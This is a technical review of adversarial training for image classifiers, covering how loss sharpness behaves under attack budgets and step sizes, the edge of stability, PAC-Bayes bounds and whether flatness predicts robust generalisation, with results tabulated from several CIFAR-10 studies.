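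In robust training, large budgets leave many attacked training images unfitted, as in Yamada and colleagues' experiments. The images that stay hard are probably much the same across networks. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) defines an image's difficulty by its average loss during training. It finds in experiments on CIFAR-10 that difficulty depends mainly on the data and the type of perturbation, rather than on the architecture or the length of training.

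### The nearest test in robust training

Cheng, Xin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?*, come closest to testing the effect of unfitted examples. They analyse an attack that follows the raw input gradient in many tiny steps with no cap on the total change, and they assume that it doesn't switch any ReLU on or off. The attack then multiplies an example's influence on training by a factor that includes e^*A*, where

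$$A=\beta\,p(1-p)\,\|\nabla_x s\|^2$$

and β is the step size times the number of steps. If β‖∇ₓ*s*‖² is 10, then e^*A* is about 1.1 for an example with a probability of 0.99 and about 8.2 for one with a probability of 0.7. A few unconfident examples can therefore dominate the updates. The usual ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, which normalise each step, reduce this imbalance.

Cheng and colleagues adversarially trained the convolutional networks AlexNet and VGG-11 on MNIST with PGD, and found that examples with a larger factor *p*(1 − *p*) generally had more influence on the weights. They also measured how much a training step on an image changed the gradient per unit of movement in the weights. This ratio, a rough measure of curvature along the direction of the step with the image held fixed, was usually much larger for an adversarial image than for its clean version.

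They say they do not directly prove that adversarial training raises the top eigenvalue. Their theoretical argument for greater curvature is also incomplete. They find that the attack adds curvature in proportion to the square of the change δ to an input value, but they treat the contribution of the clean value *x* as constant. In a linear layer, the curvature in the corresponding weights depends on (*x* + δ)², so an attack that moves a value from 1 to 0.5 lowers this factor from 1 to 0.25.

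Neither experiment varies the budget or compares networks at equal confidence on attacked images, so the evidence that poor fit contributes to the higher eigenvalues at larger budgets is indirect, and the size of its contribution is unknown. It is still reasonable to treat poor fit as the most likely reason.

### What the confidence factor leaves out

The Gauss-Newton term depends not only on confidence but also on *J*, the sensitivity of the logits to the weights, which adversarial training may reduce. *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation* (2023) points out that *J* depends partly on how sensitive each layer after the first is to its own input. It proposes that, under certain conditions, a network whose output responds more strongly to its input also has a sharper loss. Adversarial training discourages such responses, so it could flatten the loss by reducing *J* while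 sharpening it by lowering confidence. The gradient of *s* with respect to the weights would have to become about 4.6 times shorter to cancel a 21-fold rise in *p*(1 − *p*).

Sharpness can also rise while the fit improves. Feng and Paudice observed this in the early stage of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with their smallest step size, 0.005. The confidence factor, *p*(1 − *p*), can explain some of the increase, because it grows from 0.09 to 0.25 as the probability of the correct class, *p*, rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

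After that point the factor falls, so any further rise in sharpness must have another cause. In *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, Xu and Zhang (2024) found that the Hessian eigenvalues kept increasing during adversarial training, and they also held the adversarial images fixed. The training loss is still falling during robust overfitting, so improved confidence should by itself reduce the curvature. *J* or the remainder probably grew fast enough to outweigh this reduction. Poor fit could still explain differences between budgets, but this result shows that the training loss alone does not determine sharpness.

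### Collapse to a constant classifier

Liu and colleagues state in Theorem 1 that zero weights are optimal for a linear classifier once the budget is large enough. Their proof uses a threshold that depends on the weights. With three or more classes, this threshold grows without limit as the weights shrink towards zero, but the simpler argument about moving every input to zero does not need it.

Liu and colleagues do not extend the theorem to deep networks, whose loss is not convex, but a similar argument works for any classifier. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the ℓ∞ budget is at least 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. With ten equally common classes, no classifier can have an average loss below ln 10 on that image, and a network that always gives each class a probability of 0.1 achieves exactly this loss.

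Collapse can happen well below that budget if training goes badly. A ReLU unit is dead when it outputs zero for every training input. Adversarial training favours dead units, because an attack cannot change their output. If a whole layer dies, the layers before it receive no gradient and the layers after it produce the same output for every input.

Such a solution can be very flat. Suppose the last hidden layer is dead and stays dead under small changes in the weights, and the ten classes are equally common. Then only the output biases affect the loss. When they are equal, the loss is ln 10, the gradient is zero and the largest Hessian eigenvalue is 0.1, whatever the budget. Sharpness could therefore rise over a range of budgets and then drop abruptly when training fails, even though the network then classifies no better than chance.

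Not every constant classifier sits in a flat region of the loss. In the one-weight example, the classifier ignores its input at θ = 0, but at a budget of 1.2 the loss has a kink there.

### The role of model capacity

Liu and colleagues found that small networks were more prone to dead layers. On MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, their standard LeNet, with 32 and 64 channels in its two convolutional layers, reached a robust error of 8.6% under PGD. Networks with 8 and 16 channels, or 4 and 8, failed to converge when trained at a constant budget. They did learn when the budget rose gradually from zero, so good solutions existed that training at a constant budget did not reach.

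Larger networks should also fit attacked images better. If poor fit keeps the curvature high, extra capacity should lower sharpness at a given budget, and sharpness might then start to rise only at larger budgets. This matters for the 2020 eigenvalues because they came from a ResNet-18 with half the standard width. But extra weights can also make the logits more sensitive to the weights overall, which would raise sharpness. Liu and colleagues' experiments on network width measured robust error, not Hessian eigenvalues, so they do not show which effect is stronger.

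## How does sharpness change during adversarial training, and what does the step size do?

The sharpness of a trained network depends partly on the training step size. In ordinary training with full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step, sharpness typically rises to a level set by the step size and then stays there. In adversarial training, Feng and Paudice found that sharpness rises and then gradually falls. This seems to conflict with the 2020 finding that adversarial training gives sharper solutions, but the experiments differ in so many ways that both results may be correct.

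### Why large steps fail in a narrow valley

Suppose the loss is ½λ*w*², with a single weight *w* and curvature λ. Gradient descent subtracts the slope λ*w* times the step size η, so each step changes the weight to

$$w_{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t.$$

If λ is below 2/η, the factor lies between −1 and 1 and the weight approaches the minimum at zero. If λ is above 2/η, the factor is below −1, so each step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side. With a step size η of 0.1, the threshold 2/η is 20. At a curvature λ of 15, each step halves the distance to the minimum. At a curvature of 25, each step increases the distance by half, and after ten steps it is about 58 times as large.

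In a quadratic loss with many weights, gradient descent along each eigenvector of the Hessian behaves like a separate one-weight problem, so a single eigenvalue above 2/η makes it diverge. The threshold changes with the optimiser. With Polyak momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to the current one, it is (2 + 2β)/η, or 3.8/η at the common value β = 0.9. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes a general correction term that depends on the optimiser.

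### The edge of stability in ordinary training

A neural network's loss is not quadratic, and training can continue after sharpness crosses the threshold. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using full-batch gradient descent. At a step size of 0.01, sharpness rose to the threshold of 200. The weights then swung back and forth along the top eigenvector, further each time, until the loss spiked about 215 steps later.

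However, training did not diverge. The loss often rose briefly but kept falling over longer periods, while sharpness hovered at or just above 2/η. Cohen and colleagues call the initial rise in sharpness progressive sharpening and the later phase the edge of stability. They found the same pattern in convolutional networks and a small transformer.

A large difference in sharpness can therefore come from the step size alone. When Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 with extremely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. The same network trained successfully at a step size of 0.16, where the threshold is only 12.5. In another experiment, they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 after a network had reached the edge of stability. Sharpness immediately began rising again and stopped only at the new threshold.

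This pattern has exceptions. With cross-entropy loss, sharpness often drops near the end of training. With small batches instead of the full dataset, sharpness doesn't settle at a predictable level, although larger steps and smaller batches still tend to keep it lower. In networks with ReLU activations, the instability sometimes begins slightly below 2/η, possibly because of kinks in the loss.

### Sharpness under attack

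Feng and Paudice repeated this kind of experiment with adversarial training. They used full-batch gradient descent with a constant step size and squared loss, which shows the edge of stability most clearly in ordinary training. The training set consisted of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 250 from each of four classes. They trained four architectures:

| Architecture | Design | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | Two hidden layers of 256 units | 854,000 |
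| Convolutional network | Two convolutional layers and one hidden layer | 544,000 |
| ResNet | Nine residual blocks | 293,000 |
| Vision transformer | Four layers, 64 patches per image | 661,000 |

The ℓ∞ budgets were 2/255, 3/255 and 4/255, and the ℓ2 budgets were 28/255, 70/255 and 112/255. The main experiments used FGSM, and additional ones used PGD. All sharpness values are eigenvalues of the fixed-example Hessian.

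In ordinary training, sharpness rose and then oscillated around 2/η, except in the fully connected network at the smallest step size, 0.005. In adversarial training, it also rose at first, but then oscillated with a downward trend and fell well below 2/η. This happened with all four architectures, both norms and both attacks. It also happened with 600 or 800 training images, and on SVHN with the three architectures tested there (all but the fully connected network).

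The robust loss fell almost steadily while sharpness was rising, then began to oscillate at about the same time as sharpness did, though it kept falling over longer periods. Training therefore became less stable, as it does at the edge of stability, but sharpness did not stay near the usual threshold.

Sharpness might decline because the adversarial images change at every step, so each measurement of sharpness uses a slightly different loss function. To test this, Feng and Paudice replaced the attack with small random changes to the images and measured sharpness as the convolutional network trained. Sharpness behaved much as it does in ordinary training on unchanged images, so variation in the images is not enough to cause the decline.

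This control does not show which property of the attack matters. Random changes usually affect a network's output far less than adversarial changes of the same size, so the control removes most of the disturbance as well as its dependence on the weights. A closer control would use adversarial images computed against a different network, or random changes large enough to raise the loss as much as the attack does.

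The experiments also do not establish whether increasing a positive budget makes solutions flatter or sharper. Feng and Paudice compare adversarial training with ordinary training, and do not conclude either. They say they chose budgets smaller than the usual 8/255 because they were interested in how sharpness changes rather than in the highest robust accuracy.

### A model with two weights

Researchers often study the edge of stability in functions simple enough to analyse by hand. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) constructed a function on which gradient descent ends with sharpness just below 2/η. Feng and Paudice added an attacker to a different model, which Ahn and colleagues analysed in 2023.

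The model has two weights, *a* and *b*, and predicts *b*(*a* + *z*) for an input *z*. There is one training example, with input 0 and target 0. The attacker can change the input by up to ε, so the robust loss is

$$L_\varepsilon(a,b)=\max_{|\delta|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big((a+\delta)\,b\big)=\ell\big((|a|+\varepsilon)\,b\big),$$

where ℓ is the Huber loss, equal to half the squared error for errors up to 1 and linear beyond that.

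Without an attacker, the prediction is *ab*, and the loss is zero whenever either weight is zero. The sharpness at a solution (0, *b*) is *b*². Training starts at a point where *b*² − *a*² is somewhat above 2/η. Extremely small steps would leave this difference unchanged, so training would end at *a* = 0 with a sharpness above 2/η. At the actual step size η, gradient descent can't settle there. It keeps overshooting until *b* has shrunk enough to bring the sharpness just below 2/η.

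With an attacker, (0, *b*) is no longer a solution unless *b* is zero. With a step size of 0.01, for example, ordinary training ends with *b* near 14. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can change the prediction there from 0 to 1.4, which gives a Huber loss of about 0.9. The robust loss is zero only at points (*a*, 0), where the Hessian and its largest eigenvalue are

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&(|a|+\varepsilon)^2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \lambda_{\max}=(|a|+\varepsilon)^2.$$

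Some of these solutions are very sharp because *a* can be arbitrarily large, but training avoids them. While *b* is still large, *a* falls quickly towards zero and then jumps back and forth across it, staying within a multiple of √η. Meanwhile *b* keeps shrinking, because under attack the input is still ε away from zero even when *a* is zero, and so the slope of the loss with respect to *b* reaches zero only when *b* does. In ordinary training, that slope approaches zero as *a* does, so *b* stops moving.

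Feng and Paudice prove that for sufficiently small step sizes, the limiting sharpness is at most of order η + ε². It is at least ε², the minimum of (|*a*| + ε)². With a step size of 0.01 and a budget of 0.1, η + ε² is 0.02, while the limiting sharpness in ordinary training is near 200. The bound omits a constant factor, so 0.02 is only a rough guide.

Adversarial training can therefore end at a much flatter solution than ordinary training, even though a larger budget makes the loss sharper at any given solution. At *a* = 0.05, for example, the sharpness is 0.0025 with a budget of zero, 0.0225 with a budget of 0.1, and 0.0625 with a budget of 0.2. Ordinary training from this starting point doesn't end at *a* = 0.05, however.

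Adversarial training probably flattens the loss less in real networks than in this model. The weight *b* is the model's sensitivity to its input, and the attack drives it to zero, and with it the curvature *b*² in the other weight. At *b* = 0, the model predicts 0 for every input. This is correct here because the only target is 0, but a classifier that has to distinguish between images can't have zero sensitivity to them. In a real network, adversarial training may reduce the sensitivity to inputs and some of the curvature without eliminating either.

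The decline can also be slow. Once *a* is close to zero and the error is below 1, each step reduces *b* by a fraction of about ηε². With a step size of 0.01 and a budget of 0.1, that is 0.01% per step, so *b* takes about 7,000 steps to halve. With a budget of 0.01, halving would take about 700,000 steps. At small budgets, a training run could easily stop long before sharpness approaches its limit.

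A gap below 2/η is also not unique to adversarial training. Zhu and colleagues point out that in several well-understood problems, such as matrix factorisation, ordinary gradient descent often ends with sharpness further below the threshold than it does in neural networks. The two-weight model shows that an attack can produce such a gap where there was none, but it does not establish that the same mechanism operates in networks. Feng and Paudice leave the search for a general mechanism to future work.

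### Can training be unstable at low sharpness?

The threshold of 2/η comes from a smooth quadratic, and the robust loss has kinks where the worst input jumps. The two-weight model shows why this matters. Take a step size of 0.01, a budget of 0.1 and *b* = 14. When *a* is near zero, the error under attack is above 1, so the robust loss is

$$(|a|+0.1)\,b-\tfrac12.$$

With the attacked input held fixed, the largest Hessian eigenvalue is 1, far below the threshold of 200. The full Hessian has the same largest eigenvalue wherever *a* is nonzero, because the attacker has used the whole budget. Yet *a* oscillates, because the slope with respect to *a* is 14 on one side of zero and −14 on the other. Each step moves *a* by 0.14, from 0.05 to −0.09 and then back to about 0.05.

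Something similar might happen in adversarially trained networks. Because the fixed-example Hessian omits changes in the attack, training could start to oscillate even when the measured sharpness is well below 2/η. ReLU networks become unstable slightly early, which makes this more plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it with adversarial attacks. If it does happen, the decline that Feng and Paudice measured would not necessarily mean that the robust loss becomes flat over the distance of a training step. Rerunning the attack at slightly shifted weights during training would help test this.

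### Large steps in linear logistic regression

Feng and Paudice also prove results about the loss and the final direction of the weights in linear logistic regression with an ℓ∞ attack. These results don't concern sharpness, but they show another way kinks disturb training. If some linear classifier separates the data under attack, gradient descent with any constant step size eventually reaches the direction with the largest robust margin, and the loss tends to zero. An earlier result by Li and colleagues required step sizes exponentially small in the number of input dimensions.

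However, no guaranteed rate holds for all such datasets. For any budget between 0 and 2 and any sufficiently large number of steps, Feng and Paudice construct a dataset on which the loss is still above a fixed positive value after that many steps, whatever the step size. On the same dataset, the loss goes up infinitely often, whereas in ordinary logistic regression it eventually falls at every step.

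The dataset contains one example with a large input value and many tiny ones. The best weights for the tiny values are zero, because the attacker can reverse their signs. But the slope of the robust loss jumps at zero, so these weights keep overshooting zero. Each weight adds little to the loss, but together they can add more than training on the large value removes.

This is an extreme worst case. With a budget of 1 and 65 steps, the construction needs about 286 million input values, and the guaranteed minimum loss is only about 0.005. The construction rules out a general guarantee of fast convergence but is weak evidence that adversarial training on ordinary images will be slow.

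### Can the 2020 and 2026 findings both be right?

Liu and colleagues found larger Hessian eigenvalues at the end of adversarial training than at the end of ordinary training, whereas Feng and Paudice found the opposite. Their experiments on CIFAR-10 differ in almost every respect:

| | Liu and colleagues, 2020 | Feng and Paudice, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
| Gradient descent | Small batches | Full batch |
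| Step size | Starts at 0.1, divided by 10 twice | Constant |
| ℓ∞ budgets | 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 | 2/255, 3/255, 4/255 |
| Training data | CIFAR-10, ten classes | 1,000 images, four classes |
| Network | ResNet-18 at half width | Four small networks |
| Comparison | Final eigenvalues at several budgets | Sharpness throughout training, with and without an attack |

The loss function may well explain the disagreement. Under cross-entropy, ordinary training becomes flatter as the network grows confident, but in adversarial training, low confidence on attacked images can keep the curvature high. Under squared error, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the output is constant, so the main part of the Hessian does not shrink just because the network fits its data well. Squared error therefore removes much of the effect that probably made adversarial training look sharper in 2020.

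This difference matters more because the baseline is ordinary training. With full-batch descent and squared error, ordinary training ends with sharpness near 2/η, and adversarial training at the same step size η could hardly stay far above that level. With cross-entropy, the baseline can be so flat that adversarial training has little room to be flatter. Each experiment's setup may therefore have made its result more likely.

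Cutting the step size could also affect sharpness. For full-batch gradient descent without momentum, the two cuts that Liu and colleagues made would raise the threshold from 20 to 200 and then to 2,000. Small-batch training doesn't follow this threshold exactly, but smaller steps still allow sharper solutions. If large steps were limiting sharpness in adversarial training, it could rise again after each cut, as it does in ordinary training. Feng and Paudice kept the step size constant, so their experiments couldn't show this effect. Sharpness also tends to increase during robust overfitting, which often begins soon after a cut.

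The effect of batch size is harder to predict, because small batches tend to lower sharpness in ordinary training but might do so more or less strongly in adversarial training. The amount of data could also matter, since a network can fit 1,000 images more easily than a full training set, and Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness rises less on small or easy datasets. But the amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary training on the same 1,000 images still reached 2/η in nearly every case.

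The budgets are a less likely cause. Both experiments included 2/255 and 4/255, and Liu and colleagues found that adversarial training at these values led to sharper solutions than ordinary training. The larger budget of 8/255 could still explain a difference in the size of the effect.

No published experiment seems to have varied these conditions one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. The disagreement is only about how adversarial training compares with ordinary training. The 2026 results show that adversarial training does not always end with higher fixed-example sharpness, but they neither confirm nor refute the claim that sharpness increases from one positive budget to the next.

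## Does sharpness predict how well robustness generalises?

Sharpness predicts robust generalisation in some comparisons but not in others. Among networks trained at the same budget, flatter ones often have a lower robust loss on test images, and a single network becomes sharper as it overfits. Across large sets of networks, however, most sharpness measures have a weak or reversed relationship with the robust generalisation gap. Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences in how closely the networks fit their training images, which affects both sharpness and the gap. The budget can also affect both, so comparing networks trained at different budgets cannot show that sharpness does harm.

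### What a PAC-Bayes bound implies

PAC-Bayes bounds, which go back to work by David McAllester in the late 1990s, limit the test loss of a network whose weights carry random noise. Before seeing the training data, one chooses a distribution *P* over weights, called the prior. After training, one chooses another distribution *Q*, usually centred on the trained weights. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of *N* training examples, every *Q* satisfies

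$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[L^{\text{test}}\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[L^{\text{train}}\big]+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

Here *L*^test is the expected loss on new data, and KL(*Q*‖*P*) measures how far *Q* is from the prior. The bound holds for any loss that depends only on the weights and one example. The robust loss qualifies for any adversarial budget, because the worst change to an image depends only on the weights and that example. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so it has to be capped and rescaled first.

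Suppose *Q* adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation *s* to each trained weight, and *P* is the same noise around zero. Then KL(*Q*‖*P*) = ‖*w*‖²/(2*s*²). If the noise is small and the robust loss is smooth,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[L_\varepsilon(w+\nu)\big]\approx L_\varepsilon(w)+\frac{s^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H_{\text{full}}.$$

The slope of the loss drops out because the noise is as likely to point uphill as downhill. Andriushchenko and colleagues derive a similar expansion for noise proportional to the size of each weight. They also show that for small weight changes chosen to raise the loss the most, the slope dominates unless the network is at a critical point. This difference matters in adversarial training, which often stops where the loss still slopes.

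Writing *T* for the trace and leaving out the small logarithmic term, the bound becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[L_\varepsilon^{\text{test}}(w+\nu)\big]\ \lesssim\ L_\varepsilon^{\text{train}}(w)+\frac{s^2T}{2}+\frac{\|w\|}{2s\sqrt N}.$$

More noise raises the middle term and lowers the last one. At the best value of *s*, the two add up to

$$\frac32\left(\frac{T\,\|w\|^2}{4N}\right)^{1/3}.$$

So there is a theoretical reason to prefer flat solutions, but this penalty depends weakly on the trace, doubling when the trace is eight times as large.

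The penalty depends on the trace multiplied by the squared length of the weights, which solves part of the rescaling problem. Doubling every weight that feeds into batch normalisation divides the trace by four and multiplies the squared length by four, so their product stays the same. But in the two-weight model with loss ½(*ab* − 1)², the product is 4 at *a* = *b* = 1 and about 10,000 at *a* = 10, *b* = 0.1, although both solutions compute the same function.

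The bound can also be too loose to be useful. If the noise is half as long as the weights, as in Stutz and colleagues' average-case measure, KL(*Q*‖*P*) is twice the number of weights. For a ResNet-18, with about 11 million weights, and 50,000 training images, the square-root term is then about 15. The loss cannot exceed 1, so this version of the bound guarantees nothing about such a network, though a better prior can tighten it.

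Replacing the noisy loss with a Hessian trace is also a problem because the trace does not account for kinks. The robust loss 0.5|*w*| has no curvature on either side of its kink at zero, yet noise with *s* = 0.01 raises the loss at the kink by 0.004 on average. The same noise raises a smooth loss with a second derivative of 1 by only 0.00005. The fixed-example trace can be smaller than the full trace, so using it could also make the right-hand side too low for the bound to hold.

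A valid bound may still rank networks incorrectly, because it only limits how high the test loss can be. Andriushchenko and colleagues give the example of the VC dimension, a classical measure of how complex a set of models is, which appears in generalisation bounds but typically correlates negatively with the generalisation gap in experiments. Theory also doesn't have to be based on the weights. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) relates the robust gap to how fast the output can change with the input.

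### The gap, the loss and the accuracy can disagree

Studies of robust generalisation use three outcomes that do not always rise and fall together: robust test error, the gap between robust training and test error, and robust test loss. Robust test error, which is one minus robust test accuracy, equals robust training error plus the gap, so a network can have a small gap just because it does badly on its training images too. Robust test loss also depends on how confident the network is in its wrong answers, which does not affect accuracy.

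Stutz and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 that differ in all three respects. They compared their baseline, a ResNet-18 trained at 8/255 for 150 epochs, with networks trained using established variants of adversarial training, other optimisers, learning rate schedules and activation functions, and several kinds of regularisation. They measured robust error on 1,000 test images with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks than PGD. Their flatness measure is higher for sharper solutions.

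| Training method | Robust training error | Robust test error | Gap (points) | Average-case flatness | Worst-case flatness | Robust test error with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled images | 43.2% | 48.9% | 5.7 | 0.32 | 1.20 | 48.9% |
| AutoAugment (strong image distortions) | 47.9% | 54.0% | 6.1 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 53.5% |
| Adversarial weight perturbations | 43.1% | 54.3% | 11.2 | 0.35 | 2.68 | 53.6% |
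| TRADES | 15.8% | 56.7% | 40.9 | 0.57 | 2.25 | 53.4% |
| Entropy-SGD (an optimiser that seeks wide valleys) | 46.1% | 58.6% | 12.5 | 0.28 | 1.80 | 56.9% |
| SiLU activations (a smooth alternative to ReLU) | 5.6% | 60.0% | 54.4 | 1.71 | 4.20 | 53.7% |
| Label smoothing (less certain training labels) | 8.0% | 61.2% | 53.2 | 0.65 | 2.72 | 54.0% |
| Baseline | 10.7% | 62.8% | 52.1 | 1.21 | 6.48 | 54.6% |

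TRADES fits the training images much better than Entropy-SGD, so it has a lower robust test error even though its generalisation gap is more than three times as large. Which method generalises better therefore depends on whether generalisation is measured by the gap or by robust accuracy.

### Flatness across training methods

Among the networks that Stutz and colleagues trained, flatter ones tended to have a lower robust test loss. The correlation between this loss and sharpness was 0.85 for average-case sharpness (0.87 when calculated from ranks), but only 0.54 for worst-case sharpness. Networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models, were flatter and more robust than their own, but many had different architectures and all had been trained with early stopping.

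The choice of loss matters as much as the choice of measure. When Stutz and colleagues computed average-case flatness from the clean loss, its correlation with robust test loss fell from 0.85 to 0.27.

These flatness values come from test images, which limits their use for prediction because anyone who can attack labelled test images can measure robustness directly. Stutz and colleagues also computed average-case flatness on training images, where it still predicted robust test loss, but less accurately.

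Part of the correlation of 0.85 may reflect confidence rather than robustness. Doubling a network's logits leaves its predictions unchanged, but on an image that the network confidently misclassifies, it roughly doubles both the loss and the change in loss when the weights shift by a given proportion. The network then looks sharper and has a higher robust loss, although its robust error is the same. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that sharpness measures scaled to the weights remain sensitive to the size of the logits, so they also measured sharpness with normalised logits. Stutz and colleagues made no such correction. In their experiments, label smoothing, which discourages confident predictions, nearly halved average-case flatness compared with the baseline but lowered robust test error by only 1.6 points.

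How closely a network fits its training images could explain more of the pattern. For their main comparison, Stutz and colleagues tabulate 19 networks, which fall into two groups. Ten of them have a robust training error below 21%, and the other nine have one of at least 30%. The paper does not analyse the groups separately, but its table is enough to calculate these rank correlations with average-case flatness:

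| Outcome | All 19 networks | Ten that fit closely | Nine that fit less closely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust test error | 0.72 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Gap in robust error | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.22 |

Across all 19 networks, flatter solutions tend to have lower robust test error, but this link disappears within each group. The link could arise because both sharpness and robust error depend on how closely a network fits its training images. A network that fits them closely tends to be confidently wrong on many attacked test images, which raises its robust loss and makes that loss more sensitive to changes in the weights.

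Flatness may still matter despite this split. A moderate correlation is easy to miss with only nine or ten networks in a group. Flatness might also work by stopping a network from fitting its training images too closely, and comparing only networks with a similar fit would then hide part of its benefit. Stutz and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, suggesting that strong regularisation prevents robust overfitting because it leads to flatter solutions.

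The largest Hessian eigenvalue was a worse predictor. Stutz and colleagues computed it for the clean loss of nine separately trained networks and concluded that it does not correlate with robustness. In their figures, its rank correlation with robust test error is about 0.58, but with only nine networks this could be due to chance. Whether a solution counts as flat can also depend on the measure. Entropy-SGD had the flattest solution on the average-case measure but by far the largest eigenvalue, 5,773 compared with 1,990 for the baseline.

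### Flatness as one network overfits

Following one network through training keeps the architecture, data and budget fixed, which removes many of the differences between methods. In Stutz and colleagues' baseline, the best checkpoint came at epoch 60, just before the learning rate cut. After that, robust test loss, both flatness measures and the largest eigenvalue of the clean-loss Hessian all rose. Methods that avoided robust overfitting, such as training with extra unlabelled images, also avoided much of this sharpening. Early stopping consistently gave flatter, more robust solutions.

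This makes sharpness a useful warning sign of robust overfitting, but not necessarily its cause, because any two quantities that rise over the same epochs will correlate. The learning rate cut could contribute to both sharpness and overfitting, since smaller steps let training reach sharper solutions while the network starts to fit its training images more closely. Stutz and colleagues saw robust overfitting with every schedule they tried, including a constant learning rate, so the cut cannot be the only cause. It could still explain some of the increase in sharpness.

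Label smoothing is an exception to the pattern. The network stayed flatter on this measure during overfitting, but its robust test loss still increased.

Early stopping also reversed how some methods compared with the baseline. Entropy-SGD's robust test error was 4.2 points lower than the baseline's at the end of training, but 2.3 points higher with early stopping. The same reversal occurred for self-supervision (which adds the task of recognising how an image has been rotated), weight clipping and label noise. All four methods had much flatter final solutions than the baseline, but since their advantage disappeared with early stopping, much of it seems to have come from limiting late overfitting. The test used only 1,000 images, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

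### A comparison of 1,344 networks

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, tested the link on many more networks, training 1,344 on CIFAR-10. They varied eight settings: the architecture (ResNet-18 and two wider, deeper ResNets), the training method (ordinary training, PGD training, TRADES, or MART, which gives more weight to misclassified images), the number of attack steps, the batch size, and whether training used adversarial weight perturbations, data augmentation, extra data or early stopping. All adversarial training used an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Under a ten-step PGD attack, the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images ranged from 0 to 70 percentage points.

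They computed five kinds of measure on the training images, based on weight size, margins, smoothness, flatness and gradients. They compared these measures with the gap using Kendall's rank correlation, which is based on how often two quantities rank a pair of networks the same way. It is 1 if they agree on every pair, −1 if they agree on none, and 0.6 if they agree on 80%. The table gives some of the results. For the six flatness measures, a higher value means a sharper solution.

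| Measure | Gap, all networks | Gap, robust training loss up to 1.5 | Gap, similar robust training loss | Robust test accuracy, all networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-case flatness, robust loss | −0.36 | −0.15 | −0.12 | −0.42 |
| Worst-case sharpness, clean images | −0.07 | −0.26 | −0.12 | 0.18 |
| The same, relative to weight size | 0.04 | −0.29 | −0.13 | 0.33 |
| Worst-case sharpness, attacked images | −0.22 | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.22 |
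| The same, relative to weight size | −0.25 | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.21 |
| Sensitivity of error to weight noise, attacked images | 0.59 | 0.26 | −0.19 | 0.61 |
| Size of the input gradient, clean images | −0.42 | −0.63 | −0.35 | −0.17 |
| Robust training loss | −0.78 | −0.76 | −0.12 | −0.58 |

Most of the correlations between the flatness measures and the robust generalisation gap are close to zero or negative. They would be positive if sharper solutions generalised worse. Kim and colleagues conclude that flatness measures do not reliably indicate the size of the gap, and that sharper solutions can even have smaller gaps.

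Sensitivity to weight noise seems to be an exception, with a correlation of 0.59. This measure is 1/σ′, where σ′ is the largest amount of random weight noise that raises the error by less than ten percentage points. The paper describes high values as flat, but by its formula they are sharp, because the network tolerates less noise. Kim and colleagues attribute the high correlation to a difference between robust and non-robust networks. A network that already misclassifies nearly every attacked image cannot get ten points worse, so it counts as extremely flat. Its generalisation gap is also close to zero, because it fails on training and test images alike. Among networks with similar robust training loss, the correlation is −0.19.

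Networks that were sharper by the average-case measure had smaller gaps (correlation −0.36) but also lower robust test accuracy (−0.42). The non-robust networks also help explain this difference, because after ordinary training a network has almost no robust accuracy and therefore almost no gap. When Kim and colleagues left out networks with a high robust training loss, the correlation with the gap weakened to −0.15. The correlation with accuracy is consistent with Stutz and colleagues' finding that flatter networks are more robust. Kim and colleagues also note that average-case flatness predicts accuracy better than it predicts the gap.

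Robust training loss was the best single predictor of the gap, which tended to be wider when this loss was lower. Among networks that fitted their attacked training images reasonably well and trained without early stopping, those with lower worst-case sharpness on clean images had, surprisingly, larger gaps. Low training loss may also explain this result, because a network that overfits becomes very confident on its training images, and high confidence reduces the curvature of the cross-entropy loss there. The network can therefore look flat on those images and still do badly on new ones. With early stopping, the correlation between sharpness and the gap was close to zero.

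To separate sharpness from fit, Kim and colleagues grouped the networks into bands of robust training loss, each 0.1 wide, and averaged the correlations within the bands. None of the flatness measures had a clear link with the gap. Their average correlations ranged from −0.25 to 0.05, with standard deviations of around 0.2. The size of the input gradient had a stronger correlation, at −0.35. Networks whose loss was more sensitive to the input tended to have smaller gaps, which is the opposite of what one might expect from a measure of vulnerability.

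Flatness still added some information when combined with other measures. Kim and colleagues fitted linear models to predict the gap and tested them on networks left out of the fitting. Robust training loss and the input gradient together gave a rank correlation of 0.77, and adding a version of the noise-sensitivity measure raised it to 0.81. Flatness can therefore help a statistical prediction even if it predicts little on its own, though such a model does not show what causes the gap.

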